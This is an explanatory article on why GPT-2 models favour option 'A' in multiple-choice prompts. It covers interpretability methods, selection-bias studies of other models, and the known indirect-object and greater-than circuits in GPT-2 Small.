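# How GPT-2 Processes Multiple-Choice Prompts: Neurons, Attention Heads and the Preference for Option A

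## GPT-2, the multiple-choice prompt and the tools for looking inside

GPT-2 is a family of four language models that OpenAI released in stages during 2019. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). When the text is a multiple-choice question, GPT-2 often continues with the letter A, regardless of what the options are or which one is right. In *Anchored Answers*, Li and Gao (2025) called this tendency anchored bias and proposed that particular parts of the network cause it. Their study belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain a neural network's output by working out what its parts compute.

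Each option in such a question has an option letter (A, B, C, D or E) followed by an option text, the words that state the answer. The prompt includes both, and the model should output only the letter.

### Four models of one design

The four models have the same architecture but differ in size. *Model Selection Guide*, an online guide for interpretability researchers, gives the figures below. The last column is the number of layers multiplied by the number of heads.

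| Model | Parameters | Layers | Heads per layer | Width | Heads in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124M | 12 | 12 | 768 | 144 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355M | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 384 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774M | 36 | 20 | 1,280 | 720 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 48 | 25 | 1,600 | 1,200 |

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the width is the length of the vector the model keeps for each token. Some older papers list the 124M and 355M models as 117M and 345M, a wrong count that OpenAI's *gpt-2* code page corrects.

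OpenAI trained the models to predict the next token of web pages. According to Microsoft's *gpt2-large* model card, the training text was 40 GB of pages that Reddit users had linked to and that had earned at least three karma, with all Wikipedia pages removed. OpenAI did not later train the released models to follow instructions or answer questions, so GPT-2 continues a multiple-choice prompt as it would any other web text.

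Researchers choose GPT-2 because they can inspect it with little computing power and because many others have already studied it, not for the quality of its answers. The models run even on an ordinary processor, and Li and Gao say a MacBook Pro is sufficient for all their experiments. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* lets a researcher read or overwrite the output of nearly any component while the model runs. A public catalogue, Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small*, collects several sets of sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split the model's activations into pieces a person can try to interpret. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) say they worked on the GPT-2 family because of its "ubiquity in the interpretability community".

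Studying GPT-2 has drawbacks. OpenAI published no checkpoints from the middle of training, so researchers can't check when the preference for A appeared. The architecture is old, and findings about GPT-2 need to be retested before anyone applies them to a newer model. GPT-2 also has little factual knowledge, so a wrong answer may come from not knowing the right one as easily as from a bias towards a letter.

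### The three-books question

Li and Gao put every question into the same format, with no solved examples before it. The prompt starts with "Question:" and the question, followed by "Answer Choices:" and the options, each preceded by its letter, and ends with "Answer:". The last token is the colon after "Answer". The model makes its prediction at this token, which is called the final position.

Li and Gao's example describes a black, an orange and a blue book on a shelf. The blue book is to the right of the orange one, and the orange one is to the right of the black one, so the black book is leftmost. Option A names the blue book as the leftmost, B the black and C the orange. The prompt states the two facts, with a question mark after the second, but never asks which book is leftmost. Only the options show what the question is about. Li and Gao also ran a version with the option texts reordered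 (orange, blue, black), which makes C correct. GPT-2 Small scored the candidates for the next token as follows.

| Next token | First order (B correct) | Second order (C correct) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 16.28 (17.09%) | 16.27 (17.16%) |
| The | 15.61 (8.80%) | 15.72 (9.88%) |
| On | 14.68 (3.47%) | 14.79 (3.89%) |
| I | 14.53 (2.97%) | 14.48 (2.87%) |
| Correct letter | 13.34 (0.91%), rank 20 | 12.54 (0.41%), rank 34 |

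The first number in each cell is the logit, the score that the model assigns before it turns scores into probabilities. The conversion is the softmax function. For a token t with logit z(t),

p(t) = exp(z(t)) / S

where S is the sum of exp(z) over the whole vocabulary, 50,257 tokens by default in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. Dividing the probability of A by that of B cancels S:

p(A) / p(B) = exp(z(A) − z(B))

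The exponent is the logit difference, which is the logit of A minus the logit of the correct letter. In the first order it is 16.28 − 13.34 = 2.94, and exp(2.94) is about 18.9. The printed probabilities give 17.09 / 0.91, about 18.8, and rounding accounts for the gap. In the second order the difference is 3.73, which makes A about 42 times as likely as C.

Researchers like this measure because anything that raises both letters equally cancels out. For the same reason, a component that raises all the option letters equally above "The" and "On" would contribute nothing to the logit difference, even though the model might not output a letter at all without it.

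The table also shows that changing the text after A from the blue book to the orange one moves A's logit by only 0.01, so in this example that text has almost no influence on A's score. Both texts are wrong answers, so these two runs don't show whether a correct answer there would raise the score. A gets only about a sixth of the probability, and the next most likely words are ones that open sentences. "A" can also open a sentence, as in "A black book...", so part of its lead may come from its use as an English article rather than as the label of the first option.

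Removing the preference for A would not be enough to make GPT-2 Small produce the right letter. If someone found the source of A's 2.94 lead over B and removed it, the two letters would tie at 13.34, and the model would answer "The". The printout numbers its top token 0, so B's rank of 20 means that twenty tokens score above it. Nineteen of them would still score higher after the change.

GPT-2's vocabulary contains "A" and " A", the same letter without and with a space before it, as two separate tokens with their own numbers and vectors. In the three-books prompt as Li and Gao print it, the options start new lines, so the token is "A". In some of their other prompts the options run on in one line, and the token is " A". English text normally continues with a space after "Answer:", which makes " A" the natural answer token, but the printout doesn't mark spaces, so it isn't certain which of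 the two scored 16.28. Anyone who measures a logit difference has to use the same form for both letters, and any component that copies a letter from the start of a line to the answer has to turn "A" into " A".

### From tokens to logits

GPT-2 first replaces each token with a vector that encodes which token it is and where it stands in the prompt. From there on every position has a running vector, the residual stream, and the layers change it only by adding to it. In the notation of Li and Gao, for one position and layer l,

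x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) is the sum of what the attention heads of that layer add, and m(l) is what its MLP layer adds. The formula leaves out the order of events, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, spell out: attention comes first, and the MLP layer works on the stream with attention's contribution already in it.

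Attention heads are the only parts that carry information from one position to another. Researchers number layers and heads from 0, so that L8H1 is head 1 of layer 8. Each head does two separate calculations. To settle where it attends, it computes a query vector from the current position i and a key vector from every position j up to and including i, and compares them:

weight(i, j) = softmax over j of [ (x(i) W_Q) · (x(j) W_K) / √d_h ]

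The weights are positive and add up to 1. The number d_h is the width divided by the number of heads, which comes to 64 in all four models. To settle what it copies, the head multiplies each attended vector by two further matrices, value and output, and adds the weighted sum to the stream at position i:

output(i) = Σ over j of weight(i, j) · x(j) W_V W_O

A head at the final colon might put most of its weight on the letter A in the list of options, but this alone would not make A a likelier answer. W_V and W_O could turn the attended vector into an output that raises the score of " A", lowers it, or has no bearing on letters. Ferrando and colleagues report that researchers generally regard raw attention weights as an unfaithful explanation of what a model does. Large weights also call for caution because many heads routinely give them to the first token of a text. In the original GPT-2 model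 that Baroni and colleagues tested, 55% of heads gave that token at least 30% of their attention.

An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It consists of thousands of neurons, and its output is a sum over them:

m = Σ over n of k(n) v(n)

Here k(n) is the activation of neuron n, a single number that the network computes for each prompt and position, and v(n) is the neuron's value vector, which is fixed after training. A neuron whose value vector favours " A" does not promote A on a prompt where its activation is zero. Editing a value vector affects the model on every text that activates the neuron, including text that isn't multiple-choice.

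Before each attention block, before each MLP layer and once more at the very end, GPT-2 applies layer normalisation:

LN(x) = g · (x − μ) / σ + b

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of x, and g and b are weights from training, applied entry by entry. After the last normalisation the model multiplies the vector at the final position by its output matrix W_U, which contains one vector per vocabulary entry. The product is the list of logits.

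Without the final normalisation, the logits would be a sum, which Ferrando and colleagues write as the contributions of every head, every MLP layer and the original token vector, each multiplied by W_U. For GPT-2 Small that makes 144 + 12 + 1 = 157 terms, and the 2.94 of the three-books prompt would divide among them exactly, leaving aside a few constants. With normalisation, the division is only almost exact, because σ depends on the whole stream, so each component also affects how much all the others' contributions count.

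### What a component writes, and what changes without it

The logit lens applies the last normalisation and W_U to a vector from inside the network, as though it were the final one. Li and Gao take the method from a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. On the three-books prompt, a researcher could apply it to the residual stream at the colon after each of the twelve layers to see where " A" overtakes " B". Applied to the output of one head, one MLP layer or one neuron, it estimates what that component contributes to each letter's logit.

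Li and Gao's formula for scoring single components applies layer normalisation to the component's own output, which removes scale. Doubling a vector doubles its mean and its standard deviation, so the normalised result stays the same. For a single neuron, only the sign of the activation affects the score, so the neuron would get the same score whether it fired weakly or strongly. Li and Gao do first select the neurons with the largest contributions by a separate measure. On this reading, the scores show a direction but don't add up to the model's logit difference. Direct logit attribution, the more common procedure, divides the component's output by the standard deviation of the full residual stream and so keeps its size.

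Even that is an approximation to what would happen if the component's output were missing at the end. Removing the output c from the final stream r changes the logits by

LN(r) W_U − LN(r − c) W_U

and σ differs between the two terms. Baroni and colleagues compared the two quantities for every attention head of GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 texts of 512 tokens. The attribution missed the direct effect by 49% of its average size, with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%. In a version of the model from which they had removed layer normalisation by further training, the error fell to zero. Their test concerned the logit of a single token. For a difference between two letters the error may be smaller, because a change in σ stretches both logits by the same factor, but nobody should read such attributions to the second decimal.

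Ablation goes further by measuring how removing a component affects the whole run. The researcher deletes the component's output, or replaces it with its average over many texts, and lets all later layers recompute. On the three-books prompt, one could ablate L8H1 at the colon and see whether the logit difference drops below 2.94.

The two kinds of measurement can disagree badly. A head in layer 8 may write nothing towards " A" itself but activate neurons in a later MLP layer that do. The logit lens would give the head a score near zero, while ablating it would remove the push towards " A". Conversely, if a head writes strongly towards " A" but a later component compensates when the head is removed, the logit lens would give it a high score while ablation would show little effect. A real example of disagreement is a set of three "confidence neurons" that Baroni and colleagues examined in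 the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Medium. These neurons raise or lower all logits by about the same amount, which barely changes the softmax output, so their direct effect is small. Yet when the researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average, the model's prediction error rose. In the version without layer normalisation, the effect vanished. The neurons work by changing σ, so a method that holds σ constant can't detect them.

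The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the missing output. Setting the output to zero removes even what the component adds on every text, and later layers may depend on that constant part. Replacing the output with an average keeps it. This matters for anchored bias because the bias might itself be close to constant. If a neuron pushes towards " A" on every multiple-choice prompt and the researcher averages over such prompts, the replacement will contain the push, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the neuron doesn't contribute to the bias. Averaging over ordinary text would avoid this.

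Activation patching replaces an activation with the same activation from another run. In the usual design, as Baroni and colleagues define it, there is a clean prompt that the model gets right and a corrupted one that it typically gets wrong. The effect of a component is

f(corrupted run with the clean activation inserted) − f(corrupted run)

where f is usually a logit difference. The positions of the two prompts have to correspond, and for this reason Baroni and colleagues kept the length in tokens fixed across the 480 prompts of their own patching test.

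Anchored bias doesn't fit this design well. Patching between the two orders of the three-books options might show where information about the option texts travels, but it can't show where A's lead comes from. A scores 16.28 in one run and 16.27 in the other, so there is practically no difference for a transplanted activation to carry across. Neither prompt is clean either, since GPT-2 Small fails on both. A better comparison would be a prompt on which A loses its lead, perhaps one with other labels on the options. The experiment could explain the role of the letter if that prompt used different labels, or the role of the format if it left out the list of options.

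### What a correct answer requires

To answer the three-books question by reasoning, a model has to work out from two facts that the black book is leftmost and recognise the option text that matches. It also has to link that text to its letter, B, and bring the letter to the final position, so that " B" scores higher than A and higher than "The", "On" and the other words that might follow a colon.

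The architecture restricts where this can happen. Each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, and the letter B comes before its option text, so at the letter's position the network can't yet hold any information about the black book's place in option B. It has to combine the two later, either at the tokens of the option text, where a head can copy the letter from a few tokens back, or at the final colon, where heads can draw on both. In either case, attention heads have to move the information, because MLP layers move nothing between positions.

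GPT-2 Small could answer A because any of these steps failed. It could also answer A when all of them succeeded, if the rest of the network favours A more strongly than the result of the reasoning favours B. Comparing the logits of B and C within each order would help to separate these cases. If B had the higher logit when the black book was option B, and C had the higher logit when it was option C, then the content of the options would be reaching the final position even though the model answered A. The printed results for the three books list only the four top tokens and the correct letter. The correct letter scored 13.34 as B and 12.54 as C, but GPT-2 Small might well rate B above C on any prompt.

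## How often GPT-2 answers A, and what that measures

The three-books question is a single prompt in two versions. To see how common the preference for A is, Li and Gao ran all four GPT-2 models on 4,089 prompts from five datasets. A is not the correct answer to any of these prompts.

### Five datasets without a correct A

Two of the datasets come from earlier interpretability research on GPT-2. In the indirect object identification task, two people (for example, Lisa and Rachel) go somewhere, Lisa gives something away, and the model has to complete the sentence with the receiver's name, Rachel. In the greater-than task, the sentence describes a war that lasted, for example, from 1732 to a year beginning with 17, and the model has to complete the year with two digits above 32. GPT-2 does well on both tasks when they are written as ordinary sentences, and Li and Gao rewrote them as multiple-choice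 questions.

The logical deduction puzzles come from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. The three-books question is of this kind. ARC-Challenge contains grade-school science questions, and CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge.

| Dataset | Options | Prompts | Correct letter | Accuracy of guessing any letter | Accuracy of guessing any letter but A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
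| Indirect object | 2 | 1,000 | Always B | 50% | 100% |
| Logical deduction | 3 | 200 | B or C, half each | 33.3% | 50% |
| Greater-than | 4 | 1,000 | B, C or D, a third each | 25% | 33.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 907 | B, C or D | 25% | 33.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 982 | B, C, D or E | 20% | 25% |

A is the correct answer to 20.8% of the questions in the training portion of ARC-Challenge and 19.6% of those in the training portion of CommonsenseQA. Li and Gao left such questions out of their test sets so that every answer of A would be an error.

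Leaving out the questions where A is correct makes the count easy to interpret, but it also means the count can't show whether the model's choice of A depends on which option is correct. GPT-2 Small answered A on 54.6% of the ARC-Challenge prompts, where A was always wrong. If it answered A equally often on the omitted questions, its choice of A would be unrelated to which option is correct. If it answered A on 80% of them, it would be using the options to some extent despite its preference for A.

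In the indirect object prompts, option A always contains the giver's name, so a preference for the letter A, for the first option or for the giver's name would produce the same answer.

### From 17% to 100%

The table gives the share of prompts on which each model answered A. The last row is the plain average of the five datasets.

| Dataset | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 45.5% | 97.4% | 100.0% | 85.8% |
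| Logical deduction | 63.0% | 94.0% | 100.0% | 17.0% |
| Greater-than | 32.1% | 95.0% | 99.5% | 98.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 54.6% | 91.6% | 97.6% | 69.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 34.8% | 81.5% | 99.6% | 97.7% |
| Average | 46.0% | 91.9% | 99.3% | 73.7% |

Li and Gao write that GPT-2 models "consistently" favour A. That is a fair description of Large and nearly so of Medium. It fits Small less well, since on three of the five datasets Small gave some other answer more often than A. The share of A answers also doesn't rise steadily with model size. XL answers A less often on average than Medium or Large, and its lowest rate is on logical deduction, where Small's rate is highest.

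A prompt counts only if A beats every other token in the vocabulary, so the rates may understate how strongly a model prefers A to the other option letters. If "The" had scored 0.7 higher on the three-books question, that prompt would have dropped out of the count, even though A would still have been far ahead of B. Small's rate on the two-option task is only 45.5%, but if most of its remaining answers were words, it would still be choosing A over B nearly every time. Li and Gao don't break down the other answers into correct letters, wrong letters and words.

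For the rest of their study, they kept only the prompts that the model they were studying had answered with A. They used about 90% of these to locate and correct the bias, and the rest to check the correction. For XL on logical deduction, this left 31 prompts for locating and correcting the bias and 3 for checking the correction.

### Nonsense questions and solved examples

Li and Gao also built two sets of meaningless prompts. The question and option texts consist of random strings of 5 to 10 characters in one set and words drawn at random from a word list in the other. Each set has 80 prompts with two to five options. "Question:", "Answer Choices:", the option letters and "Answer:" are unchanged.

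| Share of A | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 70% | 69% | 99% | 96% |
| Random words | 65% | 82% | 95% | 100% |

The nonsense prompts have no right answer, so faulty reasoning can't explain why the models choose A. The multiple-choice frame alone is enough to produce that answer. Li and Gao conclude that the bias is insensitive to the content of the prompt. Large's results are all consistent with this, but XL answers A on nearly every nonsense prompt and on only 17% of the logical deduction puzzles. That gap is far too wide to be due to chance, even with only 80 nonsense prompts. Small's rates of 65% on nonsense and 63% on logical deduction are indistinguishable, because a rate of 65% on 80 prompts has a margin of error of about ten points either way. XL may choose A less often on readable text because such text makes other continuations, right or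 wrong, more likely than nonsense does.

Putting solved examples before the question had a large effect on some of the models. Li and Gao report these average accuracies over the five datasets:

| Average accuracy | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solved example | 46.74% | 44.44% | 38.46% | 23.34% |
| Two solved examples | 46.52% | 45.70% | 43.22% | 32.62% |

Guessing among all the options would average 30.7%, and guessing among all of them except A would average 48.3%. All four models scored below 48.3%, so if Li and Gao used the same test questions here, where A is never right, guessing among the other options would have beaten them all. XL with one example also scored below 30.7%.

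A single example still raised GPT-2 Large's average accuracy to 38.46%. Without examples, it answered A on at least 97.6% of every dataset, so its accuracy was at most 2.4% on each. The model could have improved without using the options. Li and Gao found that two examples improved on one most clearly in the indirect object task, where the correct letter is always B. If the solved examples came from the same dataset, their answer was also B, and the model could answer correctly by repeating it.

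### Four explanations for the same A

All these rates measure how often GPT-2 ranks A as the most likely next token. At least four tendencies could produce that ranking.

GPT-2 might favour the label A wherever it appears in the list, or it might favour the first option whatever its label. Li and Gao call the bias positional in the title of their paper and define it as a preference for "the first choice 'A'", which covers both. A is the first label in all their prompts, so their rates don't show whether GPT-2 favours the label or the position.

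The A might also be the English article instead of a label. The three-books example suggests this, since the strongest alternatives to A there are "The", "On" and "I". One of the neurons to which Li and Gao attribute the bias promotes "The", "This" and "An" along with " A".

Finally, GPT-2 might predict A only because it is the most likely continuation of the text, without treating the prompt as a choice between options. One possible reason is that "A" is also an article. Another is that GPT-2 copies tokens that followed earlier colons. Ignoring line breaks, three of the four top tokens in the three-books example had already followed a colon in the prompt: "On" opens the question, "A" opens the list and "The" opens each option text. B and C follow the end of an option text instead. Such copying would rank "A", "The" and "On" high and the other letters low, much as GPT-2 Small does, though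 it wouldn't explain "I". This is a guess from one prompt, and changing the first word of the question would be an easy way to check it.

The explanations are compatible, and how much each contributes may differ from model to model. They involve different parts of the network. A bias toward the token " A" could be stored in the value vector of one neuron, while a preference for whichever label comes first requires attention heads to bring that label to the final position.

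### How to tell them apart

Changing the labels separates a preference for the letter A from a preference for the first position. Letting the model write a few more words would show whether its "A" is an option label or the indefinite article at the start of a phrase. The table lists what each explanation predicts.

| Change | Letter A | First position | Article | No choice made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
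| Labels run B, C, A | Answer stays A | Answer becomes B | Answer stays A | Words such as "The" rival the labels |
| Labels are P, Q, R | No A among the labels to favour | Answer becomes P | A stays high though no option has that label | Words such as "The" rival the labels |
| Model writes on after A | The answer ends, or a colon follows | The answer ends, or a colon follows | A noun phrase follows | Ordinary text follows |

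Li and Gao looked only at the next token. *Look at the Text* (2024) notes that earlier research on selection bias had evaluated only the first token, and compares first-token results with the answers that instruction-tuned models write out. It would also be informative to test GPT-2 on a prompt with the question but no list of options. If " A" scored almost as high there, most of its score would have nothing to do with labels.

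Reordering the option texts while the letters stay in place tests whether a model connects each letter with its text, an ability that Robinson and Wingate (2022) call symbol binding in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*. They gave a model the same question with its option texts in every possible order and computed the share of orders that led to its most frequent choice of text. Four options have 24 orders. A model that always answers A chooses each text in six of them and scores 25%, the lowest possible value, while a model that always chooses the same text scores 100%. Because the letters stay in alphabetical order, a low score can't be used to separate a preference for the letter A from a preference for the first position.

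*Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors* (2024) uses the same measure for fine-tuned models. It attributes their selection bias to weak binding, in which the model outputs a preferred symbol instead of the one that belongs to the correct text. Weak binding could also explain GPT-2's preference for A, but only if GPT-2 first picks out an option text.

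A researcher can also ignore every token except the option letters. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) takes the most probable of A, B, C and D as the model's answer. With GPT-2's probabilities for these letters, a researcher could compare B with C across whole datasets, not only on the three-books question. This method always yields a letter, even when the model was about to write a sentence, so researchers should report the letters' total probability next to the comparison. In the first version of the three-books question, A, B and C together hold at most 21%, since C must be less probable than the fourth-ranked token.

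### Token bias and position bias in other models

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) made the most extensive attempt to separate the effect of an option's letter from that of its position, in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. They tested 20 models, none of them a GPT-2. They call a preference for particular option letters "token bias" and a preference for particular places in the list "position bias". Their token bias includes anything that raises a letter's score in advance, so it doesn't distinguish a preference for "A" as an option label from a preference for "A" as the English article.

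Their measure is based on the model's recall for each letter, which is how often it gives that letter when it is correct. A model without bias has about the same recall for every letter, so the standard deviation of the recalls indicates how large the bias is. A model that always answered A on four-option questions would have recalls of 100, 0, 0 and 0, with a standard deviation of 43.3 points. On ARC-Challenge without solved examples, the standard deviations for the 20 models ranged from 2.3 to 29.2 points. This measure can't be computed from Li and Gao's test sets because A is never the correct letter in them.

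Zheng and colleagues then shuffled the letters, so that the options might run B, D, A, C and a preference for one position no longer favoured one letter. In a second test, they deleted the letters and had the model choose among the option texts, which leaves only a preference for position. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, a benchmark of 57 subjects, the standard deviation was 5.5 with ordinary labels, 5.1 with shuffled labels and 1.0 without labels. Across the 20 models, deleting the letters lowered the standard deviation by an average of 6.4 points on MMLU, 5.1 on ARC-Challenge and 6.2 on CommonsenseQA. Zheng and colleagues conclude that selection bias comes mainly from token bias, and that position bias exists but is irregular.

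The shuffling result is easier to interpret than the result from deleting the letters, because Zheng and colleagues also had to change how they scored the open models when they deleted the letters. Instead of the probability of one letter, they used the likelihood of the whole option text, adjusted for its length. Part of the drop in standard deviation may come from the new scoring. The standard deviation also didn't drop in every case. For LLaMA-2 13B on ARC-Challenge, it rose from 6.0 to 11.5.

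Not all models favour A. On 1,000 MMLU questions with the correct answers spread evenly over the four letters, LLaMA 30B chose A most often (34.6%) and GPT-3.5 Turbo chose C most often (32.3%). Both results are far from GPT-2 Large's, but Zheng and colleagues compared only the option letters for LLaMA, so the numbers are hard to compare.

Of the models tested, Falcon 7B is probably the best comparison for GPT-2, since it did little better than chance when it had to answer with a letter. It got 20.9% of CommonsenseQA questions right that way, where guessing gives 20%, and the standard deviation of its recalls was 29.9. Its accuracy rose to 30.8% when it chose among the option texts instead. A model can therefore fail to give the right letter even when it has some of the relevant knowledge, and the same may be true of GPT-2.

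More recent studies still find that the order of the options matters, but they disagree about which options models favor. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer through all four places on a test for teachers. Some models avoided D, which was more noticeable than any preference for A. Each place always had the same letter, so the design can't separate token bias from position bias.

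Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025), in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, asked five models to choose between two answers, then swapped the order of the answers. When the models had a passage containing the right answer, the order made little difference to four of them. Gemma 3 12B was right 91.8% of the time when the correct answer came first and 90.7% when it came second. The researchers then replaced both options with answers unrelated to the question and treated one as the target. Llama 3.1 8B chose the target in 64.8% of cases when it came first and 10.8% when it came second. Gemma chose it more often when it came second (59.0%) than first (41.1%). When the task was to pick the more persuasive of two arguments, all five models did better if the right choice came second.

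Labruna and colleagues interpret these shifts as position bias that grows with uncertainty. But their first option was always labelled A and their second B, so the results can't distinguish a preference for a position from a preference for a letter. The link with uncertainty is still relevant to GPT-2, because it often lacks the knowledge to answer, and many of Li and Gao's real questions may be little clearer to it than the random ones. Researchers still treat the problem as open. Jiao, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Embracing Positional Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Permutation Equivariant Neural Networks*, found that some orders of the options improve accuracy, and trained another network to select such orders.

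Researchers have done part of this testing on GPT-2. Li and Gao moved the option texts in the three-books example, and Robinson and Wingate included the 1.5-billion-parameter model when they tested every option order on science questions from the OpenBookQA dataset. *Surface Form Competition* (2021) covers all four sizes on multiple-choice questions but scores the option texts, so its results can't show a preference for a letter. Li and Gao neither reordered the letters nor replaced them with other labels, and they didn't report which option letter ranked highest when all other tokens were ignored. Their rates therefore don't show whether GPT-2 favours the letter A, the first position or the article "a". Since the models run on a laptop, repeating the 4,089 prompts with the labels in a different order would take little effort.

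## The same tasks in ordinary sentences: two GPT-2 circuits that work

Two of Li and Gao's five datasets are multiple-choice versions of tasks that GPT-2 Small can do in plain sentences. For both tasks, researchers have traced how the model finds the answer and described it as a circuit, a set of components and connections that carries out the behaviour. Many of the methods for finding and checking circuits in GPT-2 also come from this work.

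### Finding the receiver's name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studies sentences in which one person gives another something, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary". A simple procedure finds it by listing the names (Mary, John, John), dropping the one that occurs twice and outputting the remaining name.

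On 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 Small scored the receiver's name above the giver's 99.3% of the time. The receiver's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, and a difference of that size makes the receiver's name about 35 times as likely as the giver's. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model. Different scoring may explain the gap, because the 99.3% comes from comparing just the two names. The receiver's name had an average probability of 49%, so accuracy would be lower if that name had to score above every other token.

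The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and mark the name as repeated |
| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | "went" | Copy information about "John" one token forward |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Second "John" | Attend to "went" and also mark the name as repeated |
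| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | "to" | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | "to" | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | "to" | Take over when the name movers are missing |

At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend back to the first one and record that the name has occurred before, and where. The induction heads also detect the repetition, but in two steps. A previous-token head copies information about the first "John" to the next word, "went", which lets an induction head at the second "John" attend to "went". The S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) then move the information about the repetition to the last token, "to". This changes the queries of the name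 movers there, so that they attend less to "John" and more to "Mary", which they copy to the output.

The S-inhibition heads carry two signals: which name to avoid and which position to avoid. To separate them, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. The results roughly fit a sum:

name difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

P is 1 when the position signal is the original one and −1 when it is reversed. T is 1 for the original name signal, 0 for a random name and −1 for the receiver's name. Reversing only the position lowered the difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model favoured "John". Reversing only the name lowered it to 1.77. The heads thus rely mainly on the position signal, which indicates a place in the sentence.

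### How path patching found the heads

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards with a method they introduced, path patching. Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output and lets everything later react, so it can't separate a head's direct effect from its effect through other heads. Path patching measures the effect of one head, the sender, on chosen receivers. The receivers can be the final logits or the queries, keys or values of later heads. The procedure has four steps:

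1. Run the original sentence and a second version with three unrelated names, and store all activations.
2. Run the original again with every head fixed at its original output, except the sender, which gets its output from the second version.
3. Record what the receivers would compute from this input.
4. Run the original once more with the recorded values inserted at the receivers, let everything after them recompute, and measure the name difference.

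With the logits as receivers, patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 sharply lowered the name difference, while patching L10H7 or L11H10 raised it. The researchers then used the queries of the first three heads as receivers and found the S-inhibition heads. Using the values of the S-inhibition heads, they found two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads, and using the keys of the induction heads, they found the previous-token heads. They also included L0H10, L5H8 and L5H9 because these heads affect the keys of the S-inhibition heads, though their attention patterns are less clear.

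This procedure lets the MLP layers recompute, so a head's "direct" effect includes its effect through them. If a head activated a neuron that promoted a certain token, this kind of path patching would attribute the effect to the head and not show the neuron.

The researchers also tested what each class does. On average, the name movers put 59% of their attention on the receiver's name. To check that these heads also copy the name, they took the vector at a name's position after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by the head's value and output matrices, and converted the result to logits. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

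The researchers found the backup heads by accident. When they ablated all three name movers, the name difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over.

### Three tests for a circuit

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside it, replacing each output with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. This average doesn't show which name is repeated, but it keeps what the sentences have in common, including that a name should come next. The circuit therefore explains why GPT-2 Small prefers "Mary" to "John", but not why it outputs a name at all.

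Let M be the full model, C the circuit and F the average name difference. The researchers set three criteria.

**Faithfulness** requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's 3.56.

**Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to behave similarly when the same heads are removed from both. For every set K of heads in the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small. If a model had two copies of a mechanism and the circuit contained only one, the circuit could be perfectly faithful and still fail this test, because removing that copy would disable the circuit but not the model. The differences were small when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But a search for the sets with the largest differences found values up to 3.09, or 87% of the original name difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the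 researchers couldn't interpret them.

**Minimality** requires every head to matter in some situation. For each head v, there should be a set K of other heads such that removing v after K changes F noticeably. All 26 heads passed, some barely. With all the other name movers removed, including the backup and negative ones, removing L9H0 lowered F only from 0.45 to 0.41. Removing L11H9 instead had the same effect. The smallest effect was about 1% of the full name difference.

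Faithfulness isn't enough to show that a circuit is complete. A simpler circuit with only 13 heads, and no backup or negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's score. But it failed the completeness test, because removing certain heads disabled it while the full model kept working without them.

The explanation also led to a successful prediction. If GPT-2 Small identifies the giver by the repeated name, repeating the receiver's name should cause errors. The researchers inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before John's gift. The name difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model scored the giver's name above the receiver's 23.4% of the time. When the inserted sentence mentioned the giver instead, that figure was 0.4%.

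The circuit consists only of attention heads, so it doesn't explain what the MLP layers contribute, though the model needs them. Ablating the first MLP layer reversed the sign of the name difference, and ablating all the others together brought it to −1.1.

### Years after 1732

The other circuit relies mainly on MLP layers. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 Small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". They measured the total probability of the two-digit endings above 32 minus the total probability of all other endings, a score that can range from −100% to 100%. The average over 10,000 sentences was 81.7%.

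For path patching, they used a second version of each sentence in which the war starts in 1701. Almost any year is later than 1701, so a component that receives this version no longer helps exclude the years before 1732.

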